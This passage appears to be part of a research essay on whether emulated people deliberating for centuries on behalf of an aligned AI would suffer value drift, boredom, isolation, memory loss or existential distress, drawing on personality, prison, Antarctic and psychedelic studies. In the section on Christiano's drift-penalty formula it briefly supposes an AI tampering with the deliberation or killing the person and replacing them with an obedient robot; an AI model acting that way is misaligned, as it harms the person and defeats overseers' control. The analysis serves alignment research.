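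Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, combined 124 longitudinal samples and found signs of personal set points. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, correlations with early childhood scores fell quickly and then levelled off at about 0.20 to 0.30. According to Damian and colleagues, the 2005 model predicted that correlations for people first tested in adolescence would fall no lower than about 0.20, before correction for measurement error. Their own uncorrected correlation of 0.23 after 50 years fits this prediction well.

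But the floor may be lower or take longer to reach. Replicability-Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) argues against an early floor in adults because correlations are lower after 20 years than after 10. Its estimates imply that the correlation for adults' traits falls by less than 1 percent a year. If it fell by exactly 1 percent a year with no floor, it would be 0.37 after a century and practically zero after a thousand years.

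Fraley and Roberts illustrate the difficulty with two curves that fit the same data on adults, one falling to zero and the other leveling off near 0.55. The table similarly compares two invented curves that both pass through the corrected figure of 0.31 at 50 years.

| Time between tests | Correlation with no floor | Correlation with a floor of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 20 years | 0.63 | 0.56 |
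| 50 years | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 years | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 500 years | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Within a lifetime, the two curves are so close that measurement error or a change of questionnaire could hide the difference. They separate clearly only over periods longer than a human life. Even a perfect record of human lives would therefore not show whether a person's values after 500 years would be related at all to their original ones.

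### The first person in the workshop

Damian and colleagues suggest that people's personalities stay similar over time partly because of their genes and partly because they seek out familiar roles and surroundings. An emulated person would keep the brain that their genes helped to build, but would lose the job, family and town that had helped keep their personality stable.

This strengthens one reader's objection to Christiano's 2012 proposal, which was that one person could hardly build a society of emulated minds while also preventing drift in themselves. Another reader worried that small early choices about the surroundings could have large and unpredictable effects. For example, someone might create an attractive companion to ease the loneliness and gradually give up the work for pleasure. As an example of how values might change, Christiano himself suggested that a person who realized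 they existed only in a hypothetical situation might revise their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

His suggestion that the person could build a community helps only if the community forms early or includes someone whose values haven't drifted. Copies made in year 20 will share any drift up to that point, so the person should save a copy on the first day, before doing anything else.

### Underestimating future change

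People may agree to a very long deliberation without realizing how much they will change. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported on studies of more than 19,000 people. At every age, people said they had changed a lot in the past decade but expected to change much less in the next one. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, and found it for values as well as for personality and tastes.

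However, this gap between remembered and predicted change could arise in either of two ways even if people understood that they would not stay the same. Someone who expects to change but cannot tell in which direction should still give their present score as the best forecast. People may also exaggerate how much they changed in the past.

Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, avoided both problems by comparing beliefs with measured change. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, and respondents rated personality traits among the most stable. Data on 166,971 people in four countries showed otherwise. For example, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations over that span, while self-esteem, which respondents had expected to change more than extraversion, rose by only 0.22. But the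 survey asked about people in general, on a rating scale without units, so it can show that people misjudge which characteristics change most, but not whether they misjudge how much they themselves will change.

The importance people attached to religion, the closest thing to a value in these data, rose by 0.35 standard deviations. Its total change over the lifespan, counting both rises and falls, was smaller than that of any other characteristic measured on a scale. This is only mild reassurance that values are stable, because an average can stay steady while individuals move in opposite directions.

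### Different idealizations, different answers

Under the definition of value drift, the earlier person judges whether a change was acceptable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has shown how important such a choice of judge is. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person would value it. He argues that there are many ways to idealize someone, that they may lead to different values, and that no fact about the world determines which way is right.

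One of his examples is a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on them regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it they would regard it as an insight into how to live. If idealized deliberation includes reading everything, it includes this book, and the order in which someone reads such books might also affect which values they end up with.

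Carlsmith argues that giving the idealized person all the facts does not solve the problem, because facts alone do not tell someone how to weigh their conflicting desires. A mind large enough to hold all the facts would also be very strange. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who begs him to give up a world of happy puppies for one filled with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This version cannot explain why the patterns matter, and the ordinary Carlsmith cannot tell whether his successor has discovered something precious or made a mistake.

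People could instead use their present wishes to choose the method of idealization, but those wishes may conflict or be mistaken. Letting the idealized self choose the method is circular, because that self is a product of the method. Approval afterwards is also weak evidence that a change was for the better, since successful brainwashing could leave its victim grateful.

Carlsmith accepts that different idealized selves might agree on a lot. Few of his own would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake for him. But he concludes that people must partly decide, rather than simply discover, which versions of themselves to trust. In alignment, a designer who chooses between a century alone and a tree of two-hour copies may therefore also be choosing between different values, even if everyone involved stays sane.

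Christiano replied that idealization works better as a rule of thumb than as a definition of what is good. People can take small steps, with the person at each stage endorsing the next step, rather than choosing a final ideal self. They might begin by removing the risk of extinction, and then trust their safer selves to decide how to continue. He admitted that this approach becomes less useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems, and that even a simple step could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

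Small steps are clearly safer than a leap to a galaxy-sized brain, because people can understand what they are agreeing to. But a person may approve of each day's changes and still end up with values that would have horrified them ten years earlier.

### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment, worries that human values may work properly only in conditions like those that formed them. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift. Human moral judgments might fail similarly when people face choices or ways of living that nobody has faced before.

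Another alignment researcher agreed that quick intuitions would probably go badly wrong, but had more confidence in explicit reasoning, which has served people well in environments very different from those of their ancestors. Dai answered that explicit reasoning can be wrong for a long time, and that only a small fraction of people may ever reach the right conclusions through it. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction.

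Dai guessed that people will lose more than 50 percent of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed that they will lose about 10 percent to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10 percent to harder ones. Christiano saw little evidence that societies often get permanently stuck with bad ideas, while Dai pointed out that nobody can look into the far future for such evidence. Neither guess is based on data, and both concern whole societies rather than one person.

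The panel studies cannot settle this disagreement, since everyone in them lived an ordinary human life. If Dai is right, the stability those studies found would be weak evidence about the values of someone living very differently. A cautious designer would keep the deliberator's surroundings as familiar as possible, at least at first.

### Charging for each hour's change

Christiano later sketched a way to include the cost of drift in an AI's goal. Real people would deliberate for as long as they liked while the AI kept them safe. At short intervals, such as every hour, the goal would take account of how a person would answer this question: how much of your value was lost by replacing yourself with the person you became? The answers run from 0 percent, if nothing was lost, to 100 percent. At the end, the person scores the outcome from 0 for a barren universe to 100 percent for the best possible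 one. The AI's goal is to maximize

*U = S × (1 − ℓ<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − ℓ<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − ℓ<sub>n</sub>),*

where *S* is the final score and each *ℓ* is the loss in one interval.

Christiano multiplied the fractions retained each hour because adding hourly scores would let many good hours make up for one catastrophe. If the AI killed the person and replaced them with an obedient robot, the loss for that hour would be 100 percent and the product would be zero, however highly the robot scored the result. He thought this way of combining the numbers had many problems but the general direction was promising.

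One problem is that tiny losses add up quickly. A year of 16-hour days has 5,840 waking hours. If a person loses 0.01 percent of their remaining value each hour, about 56 percent is left after a year (0.9999<sup>5,840</sup>) and 0.3 percent after ten years.

| Loss per waking hour | Left after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 56% | 0.3% | Practically nothing |
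| 0.001% | 94% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 94% | 56% |

To keep 90 percent of a value for a century, a person could lose no more than about one part in 5.5 million each waking hour. Nobody can judge themselves that precisely. Someone who rounded to the nearest 0.01 percent would report an hourly loss of 0.004 percent as zero. After ten years, a calculation from those reports would show no loss, although only about 10 percent of the value remained.

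The formula can also overstate a loss. If a person becomes bitter one week and recovers the next, it counts the first change as a loss but doesn't offset it with the recovery. Total movement can be much larger than net movement. In the data from Wright and colleagues, average conscientiousness was 0.48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15, but its yearly rises and falls added up to 1.91, although some of that is probably noise.

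Slow change in one direction may barely register. Suppose that people mind a change only a quarter as much when it is half as large. If a change would count as a 50 percent loss when it happened all at once, it would count as a loss of less than 0.01 percent in total when spread evenly over the 5,840 waking hours of a year, with people asked about it each hour. Asking more often would make the total smaller still.

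### When the changed person approves

Drift is hardest to catch when a person's new values lead them to approve of it. Kim, from the earlier example, slowly acquires a taste for theft. If Kim judges each hour's change after it has happened, a slightly more thievish Kim sees nothing wrong and reports a loss of zero every time. Ten years later, Kim is a thief who gives a high score to a world that suits thieves, and the formula counts this as a success.

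The formula does better if the earlier self judges the later one. Kim at noon could look at a prediction of Kim at one o'clock and say how much would be lost. This would catch a sudden change, such as a brain injury or replacement by a robot, and would suit Christiano's main purpose of stopping the AI from tampering with the deliberation. But it would miss slow drift, because each hour's judge has already drifted almost as far as the person they are judging.

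A copy of Kim saved at the start could compare the first day with the last. The copy would certainly object to ten years of growing fondness for theft, but it might also object to a real moral discovery that took Kim ten years to understand. If the later Kim explains the discovery, the copy may accept it. But a persuasive explanation could win over the copy whether or not the change was an improvement, as Carlsmith's novel would.

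A designer could save copies of the person at several dates and show each copy the new values and how they arose. The copies should give a first verdict before they hear the later person's arguments. If the oldest copies object and the recent ones do not, the values have probably changed gradually, and the designer could pause the deliberation and investigate why. A change that began with a new fact or a corrected mistake would deserve more trust than one that began with loneliness, habit or a pleasant distraction.

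## Isolation, boredom and the prospect of an endless life

Readers who discussed Christiano's proposal in 2012 raised both loneliness and distraction. The critic who compared the proposal to being confined for life with one moral question saw no easy way to keep the simulated person from becoming resentful or mentally ill. A designer can't simply remove the parts of the brain that produce boredom and resentment. If the simulation stops as soon as the person answers, they may think mainly about their approaching death.

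When Christiano replied that the person could build a pleasant workplace and a community, the critic worried that the person would enjoy themselves there and put off the question indefinitely. Creating a world from nothing might also change the person's character, as an untested psychedelic drug might.

Wei Dai later described a gentler starting point, in which the emulated person lives with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Another researcher said he would often trust real people living through a situation over idealized people reasoning about it from far away. Christiano answered that idealized people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views.

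Dai's version removes most of the hardships of the box, but the person may still have to stay in it for a very long time. Evidence on how isolation and monotony affect people covers periods of minutes, months and, in a few cases, more than a year.

### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

*Just think* (2014), by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, describes 11 studies, most of which left people alone with their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes. In the best-known one, students first tried a mild electric shock, then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that would give them another. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid a second shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button. One man gave himself 190 shocks. Wilson's team concluded that many people would rather have an unpleasant experience than be left with their thoughts.

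The participants' ratings don't fit this conclusion well. Nelson (2014), in *Maybe people actually enjoy being alone with their thoughts*, reanalyzed data from 663 people in the first nine studies and found that about 70 percent rated the time at least "somewhat enjoyable". Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, pointed out that most of the 42 participants never pressed the button. Of the 18 who did, 14 said they were curious about the shock, and only four mentioned boredom.

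Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that everyone had already felt the shock, so there was little left to be curious about. They added that 32 to 54 percent of participants, depending on the study, admitted breaking the rules by doing something else, such as looking at their phones.

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested the two explanations. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, and offered separate buttons for weaker, familiar, stronger and random shocks. Someone who only wanted a distraction could have used the weakest, but most people tried every kind. In another experiment, 88 percent gave themselves shocks even though they could have pressed a button that did nothing. People also pressed most often in the first few minutes, but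 if they had found their thoughts increasingly unbearable, they would have pressed more over time.

One of Eder and colleagues' results is weaker than it looks. If people press because they are curious about the shocks, fewer should press after sampling them all beforehand. The share who pressed did fall, from 62 of 70 people to 47 of 59. Eder and colleagues report this fall as statistically significant, but their figures match a test that treats the first group's percentage as exact. If we allow for chance in both groups, a fall this large would happen about 8 times in 100 even if sampling the shocks made no difference. The other results still make curiosity the better explanation.

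People may also dislike thinking less than they expect to. Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about thinking*, asked students to predict how enjoyable and engaging they would find 20 minutes of waiting. Thirty of them then waited in a dark booth wearing noise-proof headphones. They had predicted an average of 2.8 on a seven-point scale and afterwards reported 3.7, slightly below the middle.

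People enjoy time alone much more when they have something to do. In one of Wilson's studies, 15 people who read, listened to music or browsed the web at home rated their enjoyment at 6.9 out of 9, while 15 who only thought rated it at 3.2. *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2018) reports a preference for doing over thinking in each of the 11 countries tested, among 2,557 people in total. An HCH node has a question to answer and can write things down, so its situation is closer to that of the people with something to do. These experiments give little reason to expect that two hours alone would distress it.

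### Months in a prison cell

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell, with almost no social contact. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined five studies of 4,517 prisoners and found that psychological symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse in those who had been isolated than in other prisoners. If symptoms follow bell curves, a random isolated prisoner would have worse symptoms than a random prisoner from the general prison population about 62 times in 100. The difference appeared in mood, hostility and psychotic symptoms, so the finding is relevant to sanity as well as happiness.

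Luigi and colleagues also describe a study of 229,274 people released from prison. Those who had been in solitary confinement were 1.78 times as likely to kill themselves within a year of release, after adjustment for factors such as previous mental health treatment.

Researchers disagree about how much of this harm comes from isolation. Haney (2018), in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, writes that studies have consistently found harm since the early nineteenth century. Morgan, Gendreau and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative syntheses of the effects of administrative segregation on inmates' well-being*, tentatively suggest that isolation may do no more damage than ordinary imprisonment. Luigi's team objects that between 48 and 67 percent of the 2016 synthesis's effect sizes on psychological symptoms came from a single Colorado study.

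### The dispute over Colorado

*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) tested about 270 male prisoners roughly every three months for a year. After disciplinary hearings, the prison system sent some to long-term segregation, alone for about 23 hours a day, and returned others to the general prison population. A third group lived in a psychiatric prison. The researchers expected the segregated men to deteriorate, especially those with a mental illness.

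Instead, all the groups improved somewhat at first and then stayed fairly steady. Over the year, 20 percent of the men got better, 7 percent got worse, and the rest changed little. Men with a mental illness had more symptoms than the others wherever they lived.

The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian has often testified in court about the effects of solitary confinement. In *“Fatal Flaws” in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study*, Grassian (2010) argued that prisoners had good reason to hide their distress on questionnaires, because other inmates might exploit any weakness and a parole board might hold it against them. He also cited prison records of 37 psychiatric emergencies among 59 mentally ill men in segregation, but only 3 among 33 mentally ill men in the general population.

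Maureen O'Keefe, who led the research and worked for the Colorado prison department, responded in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). She noted that the men had reported far more distress than ordinary adults do, so they were not hiding all of it. The emergency records count episodes rather than people, and one man with many episodes had harmed himself repeatedly before the study began. About twice as many men had emergencies in the psychiatric prison as in the mentally ill group in segregation, but this does not show that psychiatric care was twice as harmful. She conceded that the ratings by guards and clinicians had added little, and that her team should have examined the men's medical histories more thoroughly.

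Another weakness, which is harder to answer, is that the men had already spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, by O'Keefe's own account. If isolation does most of its damage in the first month, the study could not have measured that damage as a change between tests. The study therefore gives some evidence against a steady decline over a year, but very little about the first few weeks.

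The conditions were also milder than in many prisons, because well-behaved men could earn televisions in their cells and more family visits. O'Keefe advises against applying the results to harsher places.

### Separating isolation from force and illness

Prisons isolate people who are already more disturbed than average. O'Keefe and colleagues put the rate of serious mental illness at about 18 percent among American prisoners, and estimate that mental illness is 50 percent more common in segregation than in the general prison population. That would make the rate of serious illness in segregation about 27 percent. If isolation had no effect, and seriously ill people scored a full standard deviation worse than others, the extra illness would create a gap of only 0.09 standard deviations between the groups, much less than the 0.45 that Luigi's team found. But prisons may also be more likely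 to isolate angry or impulsive people, which could account for more of the gap.

Mental illness probably also makes isolation more dangerous. The review *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* reports that prisoners isolated as punishment have a higher risk of self-harm, and that the risk is even higher for those with an existing mental disorder.

Healthy volunteers who spend the Antarctic winter together commonly sleep badly, become irritable, feel low and have trouble concentrating, according to a 2008 review by Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld. Only about 5 percent had symptoms serious enough for a psychiatric diagnosis. Some people benefit, and Palinkas had earlier found that US Navy men who spent a winter there were hospitalized less often afterwards than men who had qualified but not gone.

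However, a person can function well while their brain changes. In 2019, Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported on nine people who spent 14 months at a German Antarctic station. Their dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps form memories, had shrunk by about 7 percent compared with that of people who stayed at home. The group was very small, and monotony, cold and darkness may all have contributed to the shrinkage. A faithful emulation of a human brain might change in the same way if its virtual surroundings were dull enough.

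The Mars-500 experiment isolated six men without the cold and the danger, in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, ending in November 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that the men reacted very differently. Two showed no disturbance or distress. One reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, another developed lasting insomnia and became less alert, and two men accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts that the crew reported. The organizers had selected all six carefully, so even good screening did not reliably predict who would cope.

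A few volunteers have spent months alone. The French geologist Michel Siffre lived in a Texas cave for about six months in 1972 and became so depressed that he considered suicide. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini spent 500 days in a cave near Granada, ending in April 2023, apart from about a week alone in a tent after equipment failed. She read dozens of books, sometimes heard sounds that weren't there, and told reporters that she had not wanted to leave. She guessed she had been underground for about 160 days.

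| Setting | Longest period | Company | Chosen freely | Screened for mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking experiments | 20 minutes | None | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Colorado segregation | A year of testing | Very little | No | No, and many were ill |
| Antarctic winters | About 14 months | A small crew | Yes | Yes |
| Mars-500 | 17 months | Five others | Yes | Yes |
| Solo cave stays | 16 months | None | Yes | Varied |

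Every row of the table involves monotony, so we can't tell from it how much harm monotony does by itself. Choice and company seem to help, since most members of the volunteer crews stayed well enough to work for a year or more. But Siffre chose to go underground and still came close to breaking down. The emulated person in Christiano's workshop might be alone only briefly but would be unable to leave, whereas Flamini, the Mars-500 crew and people on voluntary silent retreats could all go home if they had to. If someone consents before a scan, the emulated person wakes up in a situation that only their earlier self chose, so a designer who wanted the benefits of choice would have to give the emulated person some way to stop.

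### Three hundred years at the age of 42

For periods longer than a human life, there are arguments but no evidence. The best known is in Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), which takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. By the end she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

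Williams distinguishes desires that people have only if they expect to go on living from desires that give them a reason to. Someone who expects to live another year wants to be free of toothache during it, but that is no reason to live the year. Williams calls desires that do give a reason, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, categorical desires, and thinks an early death is bad because it frustrates them.

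He then sets two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person who lives it must be the same person who wants it now, and the life must suit the aims that now make that person want to survive. These conditions lead to a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a woman of that character will eventually have happened to her, and she will run out of categorical desires. If her character changes enough to supply new ones, the later person may care about nothing Elina cares about. Even if that person is still Elina in some sense, Elina's present aims give her little reason to look forward to that life.

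The dilemma also applies to very long deliberation. A deliberator whose character never changes may stop caring about the question, while one who changes enough to stay interested may no longer have the values the designer wanted to consult.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures. Some experiences are satisfying only once, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that you can. Others, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, keep their appeal if a person spaces them out and mixes them with other things. Fischer also argued that people can welcome a change of character if it comes about in the right way, as they do when they look forward to growing up or learning from experience.

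In *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa question Williams's account of boredom. They distinguish situational boredom, which is boredom with a particular activity, from habitual boredom, in which a person finds nearly everything dull. Repetition can cause situational boredom, but doing something else relieves it. Williams's argument requires habitual boredom. Drawing on psychological research, Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue that this kind depends on how a person engages with the world and need not follow from having already done everything.

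These replies give good reason to think that boredom is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely, because the research covers only ordinary lifetimes. Choosing someone with a lively mind may not help for long, since personality at 16 only weakly predicts personality at 66.

Fischer's reply also helps the person more than the designer. Music and good dinners might keep someone happy for a thousand years without making them care about a moral question they have already considered from every side. A happy person with no interest in the question is what the 2012 critic feared when he predicted endless delay. To avoid this, the question would have to stay interesting. A broad question, such as how civilization should develop, has new parts to explore for much longer than a narrow one, such as whether to cure one man of cancer.

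### Minds that stiffen with experience

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that emulated minds will become less flexible as they gain experience, even without biological decay such as clogged arteries or dying cells. He compares them to large computer programs, which become harder to modify as programmers keep adapting them to new uses. Employers would eventually prefer copies with less experience, and old emulations would retire.

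Older people tend to be worse than younger people at solving unfamiliar problems, although they often know more. People gain experience as their brains age, so studies of ordinary ageing can't easily separate the effects of experience from those of decay. Michael Ramscar and colleagues tried to separate them in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (2014) by training computer models on increasing amounts of text. The models trained on more text reproduced some of the slower responses of older adults, although nothing in them had decayed. This supports Hanson's view that experience alone has drawbacks. It doesn't show that these drawbacks keep growing for centuries, and we may learn little about moral reasoning from models of word learning.

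If Hanson is right, a person in year 300 might defend the framework they built in year 40 because they can no longer think outside it. They could restore a younger saved copy of themselves, but it would lack the 260 years of work in between. Or they could keep that work and ask the younger, more flexible copy to criticize it.

### How much a person can remember

A deliberator could also run out of room for memories. In 1986, Thomas Landauer used the rates at which people learn and forget to estimate that an adult retains roughly a billion bits, about 125 megabytes. The brain's raw capacity looks far larger. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that connections between neurons in a rat's hippocampus came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each connection could hold about 4.7 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 26). If a human brain has 100 trillion such connections, it could hold 470 trillion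 bits, about 470,000 times Landauer's estimate.

Experimenters haven't found a limit on how much people can remember either. Lionel Standing (1973) showed people 10,000 pictures over several days, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen before. They chose correctly 83 percent of the time. Someone who remembers a share *m* of the pictures and guesses on the rest will be right with probability *m + (1 − m)/2*, so 83 percent correct means *m* is 0.66, or about 6,600 pictures.

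Raw capacity is a poor measure of useful memory, though, because the brain stores many memories in the same connections, where they can interfere with each other. In the Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory, a large network of *N* artificial neurons can store about 0.14*N* random patterns. If it learns many more, it can no longer recall any of them properly. Other versions of the model weaken old memories as new ones arrive, so the network always remembers recent patterns but gradually loses earlier ones.

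Human forgetting looks more like the gradual kind, which suggests that an emulated person would lose their early memories rather than suddenly lose everything. Well-learned material can last for decades, though nobody knows how much would be left after 500 years. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested more than 700 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years before. Their knowledge fell for the first three to six years, and much of what remained lasted for another 25 years or more.

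Forgetting might ease the boredom that Williams described, since a person could enjoy a favourite novel as if it were new. It would be less helpful in deliberation, because by year 130 the person might remember what they concluded in year 30 but not why, and would have to trust their notes.

Even good notes take time to read. If a person wrote enough each week to fill one hour of later reading, then after a century the notes would take 5,200 hours to read, or two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. After 10,000 years they would take 250 years, and the person might forget the beginning before reaching the end. Summaries would be quicker to read, but whoever wrote them would have to decide what the person would not need to see again.

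## Distress and disorientation from existential questions

A deliberator with good company, pleasant surroundings and complete notes would still have to think about what matters, what is real and who they are. Some people find these questions deeply upsetting. It is often unclear whether the questions cause the distress or people who are already distressed ask them more. The difference matters because the designer of the deliberation can choose a calm person to copy but can't leave out the questions.

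### Hume's despair and his dinner

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of book 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume describes how his own arguments drove him to despair. He had argued that reason, followed strictly, destroys itself. Someone who reaches a conclusion should allow for the chance that they reasoned badly. They should also allow for error in their estimate of that chance, and so on. If each check leaves 95 percent of the previous confidence, less than half is left after 14 checks (0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.49). Hume thought people escape this only because such remote reasoning is hard to follow and soon stops affecting them.

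The argument has a gap, because a check can also raise confidence, as when someone rechecks a sum and finds no mistake. But Hume found it compelling. After dwelling on this and other contradictions, he was ready to reject all belief. He no longer knew where or what he was, and imagined himself surrounded by darkness.

Hume regained the confidence he had lost through reflection by returning to ordinary life, without answering any of the arguments behind his doubts. "I dine, I play a game of back-gammon," he wrote, and after three or four hours of amusement his speculations seemed so cold and ridiculous that he could not bring himself to resume them. His curiosity returned later, when he was tired of company. He also noticed that his opinions weakened when nobody else approved of them.

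Hume took more than two hours to recover from his distress. A copy of a person running as a two-hour node that reached the same state after 90 minutes would have to answer while still in it. A person with a century to deliberate would have time to recover over dinner, but might then drop the question, as Hume wanted to when he felt ready to throw his books into the fire.

Hume was writing for effect and may have exaggerated, but he had suffered a similar illness before. In a letter to a doctor in 1734, he wrote that reflections on death, poverty and pain are useful in an active life but in solitude mostly wear a person out.

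### The same question in different moods

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema studied rumination, in which people keep thinking about their low mood, its causes and its meaning instead of doing something about it. She and Jannay Morrow had measured the moods and habits of Stanford students two weeks before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Students who tended to ruminate were more depressed afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier depression, so rumination was more than a symptom of the mood they were already in.

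In a 1993 experiment, Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow asked some people to spend eight minutes thinking about topics such as what their feelings might mean, and others to picture neutral things such as clouds. Rumination worsened the mood of people who already felt low, but did not affect the mood of those who didn't. In later experiments with Sonja Lyubomirsky, people in a low mood also came up with poorer solutions to everyday problems after ruminating.

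A question that is harmless to someone in a good mood may harm the same person when their mood is low. How they think about it also matters. In 2003, Wendy Treynor, Richard Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema distinguished brooding, which is passive and gloomy, from reflection, which is a deliberate attempt to understand. Brooding predicted more depression a year later, while reflection was associated with more depression at the time but less a year later.

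Deliberation should resemble reflection, although these studies asked about people's own feelings, not metaphysics. If a designer scanned the person on a good day, every short-lived copy would start in a good mood. Someone who deliberates for a century is bound to have low moods, and will always have a question to brood on.

### Doubting what is real

People with depersonalization feel detached from their own mind or body, and people with derealization feel that the world is unreal. According to the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, some people with these symptoms obsess about whether they really exist. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also get stuck on questions they cannot settle, such as whether anyone else is conscious.

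In depersonalization, the feeling of unreality often comes before the existential question. It may begin with panic, severe stress or cannabis. Elaine Hunter and colleagues proposed in 2003 that brief feelings of unreality are common and that most people ignore them. In their account, someone who takes such a feeling as a sign of madness becomes anxious and watches for the next one, and the anxiety brings the feeling back. Obsessions may develop in a similar way. In 1978, Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva found that about 80 percent of people without a disorder had unwanted thoughts much like those of patients, but could dismiss them more easily.

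On this account, a strange question is harmful mainly when a person can't stop thinking about it. Treatment for obsessions teaches people to leave such questions unanswered, but a deliberator's job is to keep working on them. An emulated person would also have good reason to wonder whether their surroundings are real.

### Existential struggle after psychedelics

Robinson, Luke and colleagues (2026), in *Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences*, surveyed 6,476 people who had used psychedelics. They asked about difficulties that lasted more than a day after the drug wore off. Existential struggle was the most common, at 36.6 percent. People rated it the most severe difficulty, but also the one that contributed most to healing. About 10 percent had some kind of difficulty for over a year.

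These rates may be too high for psychedelic users in general, since participants chose to take part. In a representative American survey that Robinson and colleagues cite, 9 percent of classic psychedelic users had trouble functioning for more than a day, although that is a stricter criterion.

An earlier survey, *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs*, covered 608 people, all of whom had had lasting difficulties. In *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 of them who had described existential struggle. Fifteen had felt that they or the world were unreal, and 12 could not stop trying to make sense of their experience. Like Hume, they recovered partly by doing something else. "Grounding" practices such as yoga, swimming or walking barefoot helped 22 of the 26, and one man held on to the routine of going to work. Another made peace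 with not knowing the answer.

The drug may have caused both the distress and the questions, so these cases don't show that the questions alone are harmful. Many of the 26 had also been going through a stressful or unsettled time beforehand, and only two reported no significant personal difficulties. But the drugs wear off within hours or days, and the search for meaning went on for much longer, so it may have prolonged the distress even if it didn't start it. *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences* describes clients who kept looking for answers about death, God and time, and became anxious when they sensed that there might be none.

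### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people defend their culture's values partly to control their fear of death. In a 1989 experiment, 22 American judges set bail for a woman facing a prostitution charge. Those who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. If such a brief reminder really had such a large effect, a deliberator who thought about mortality might become much more rigid. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments seemed to support the theory, with an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and people's responses.

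The effect has not held up well in larger, preregistered tests. *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, repeated an experiment in which thinking about death had made Americans more favourable to a pro-American writer than to a critic of the country. The study found no such effect in data from 1,550 people in 17 laboratories, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Supporters of the theory objected that many of the laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. But Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in two preregistered experiments.

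As with ego depletion, the published evidence that thoughts of death affect judgment looked much stronger than the results of later tests. A passing thought of death probably has little effect on a person's judgment. However, the experiments took only minutes and no participant was facing death, so they provide little evidence about a copy that fears its own ending.

### A breakdown among alignment researchers

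Jessica Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researched AI alignment. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she describes a psychotic break in October 2017. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for several days she hardly moved for fear of hurting people. Taylor connects this to an environment in which people told her that writing openly about AI could endanger the world. Her fears also involved her research. She imagined someone threatening her with a gun and considered how to respond under different decision theories.

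Taylor herself mentions other possible causes, including psychedelics, lost sleep and social pressure. In the replies, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander put more weight on drug use and the influence of a particular social circle than on the organizations, and Taylor disputed parts of his account. She says most people around MIRI did not have psychotic breaks. With so many possible causes, her story can't show that thinking about catastrophe makes people psychotic, but it does illustrate how someone's work can supply the content of their delusions.

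### Delusions formed with chatbots

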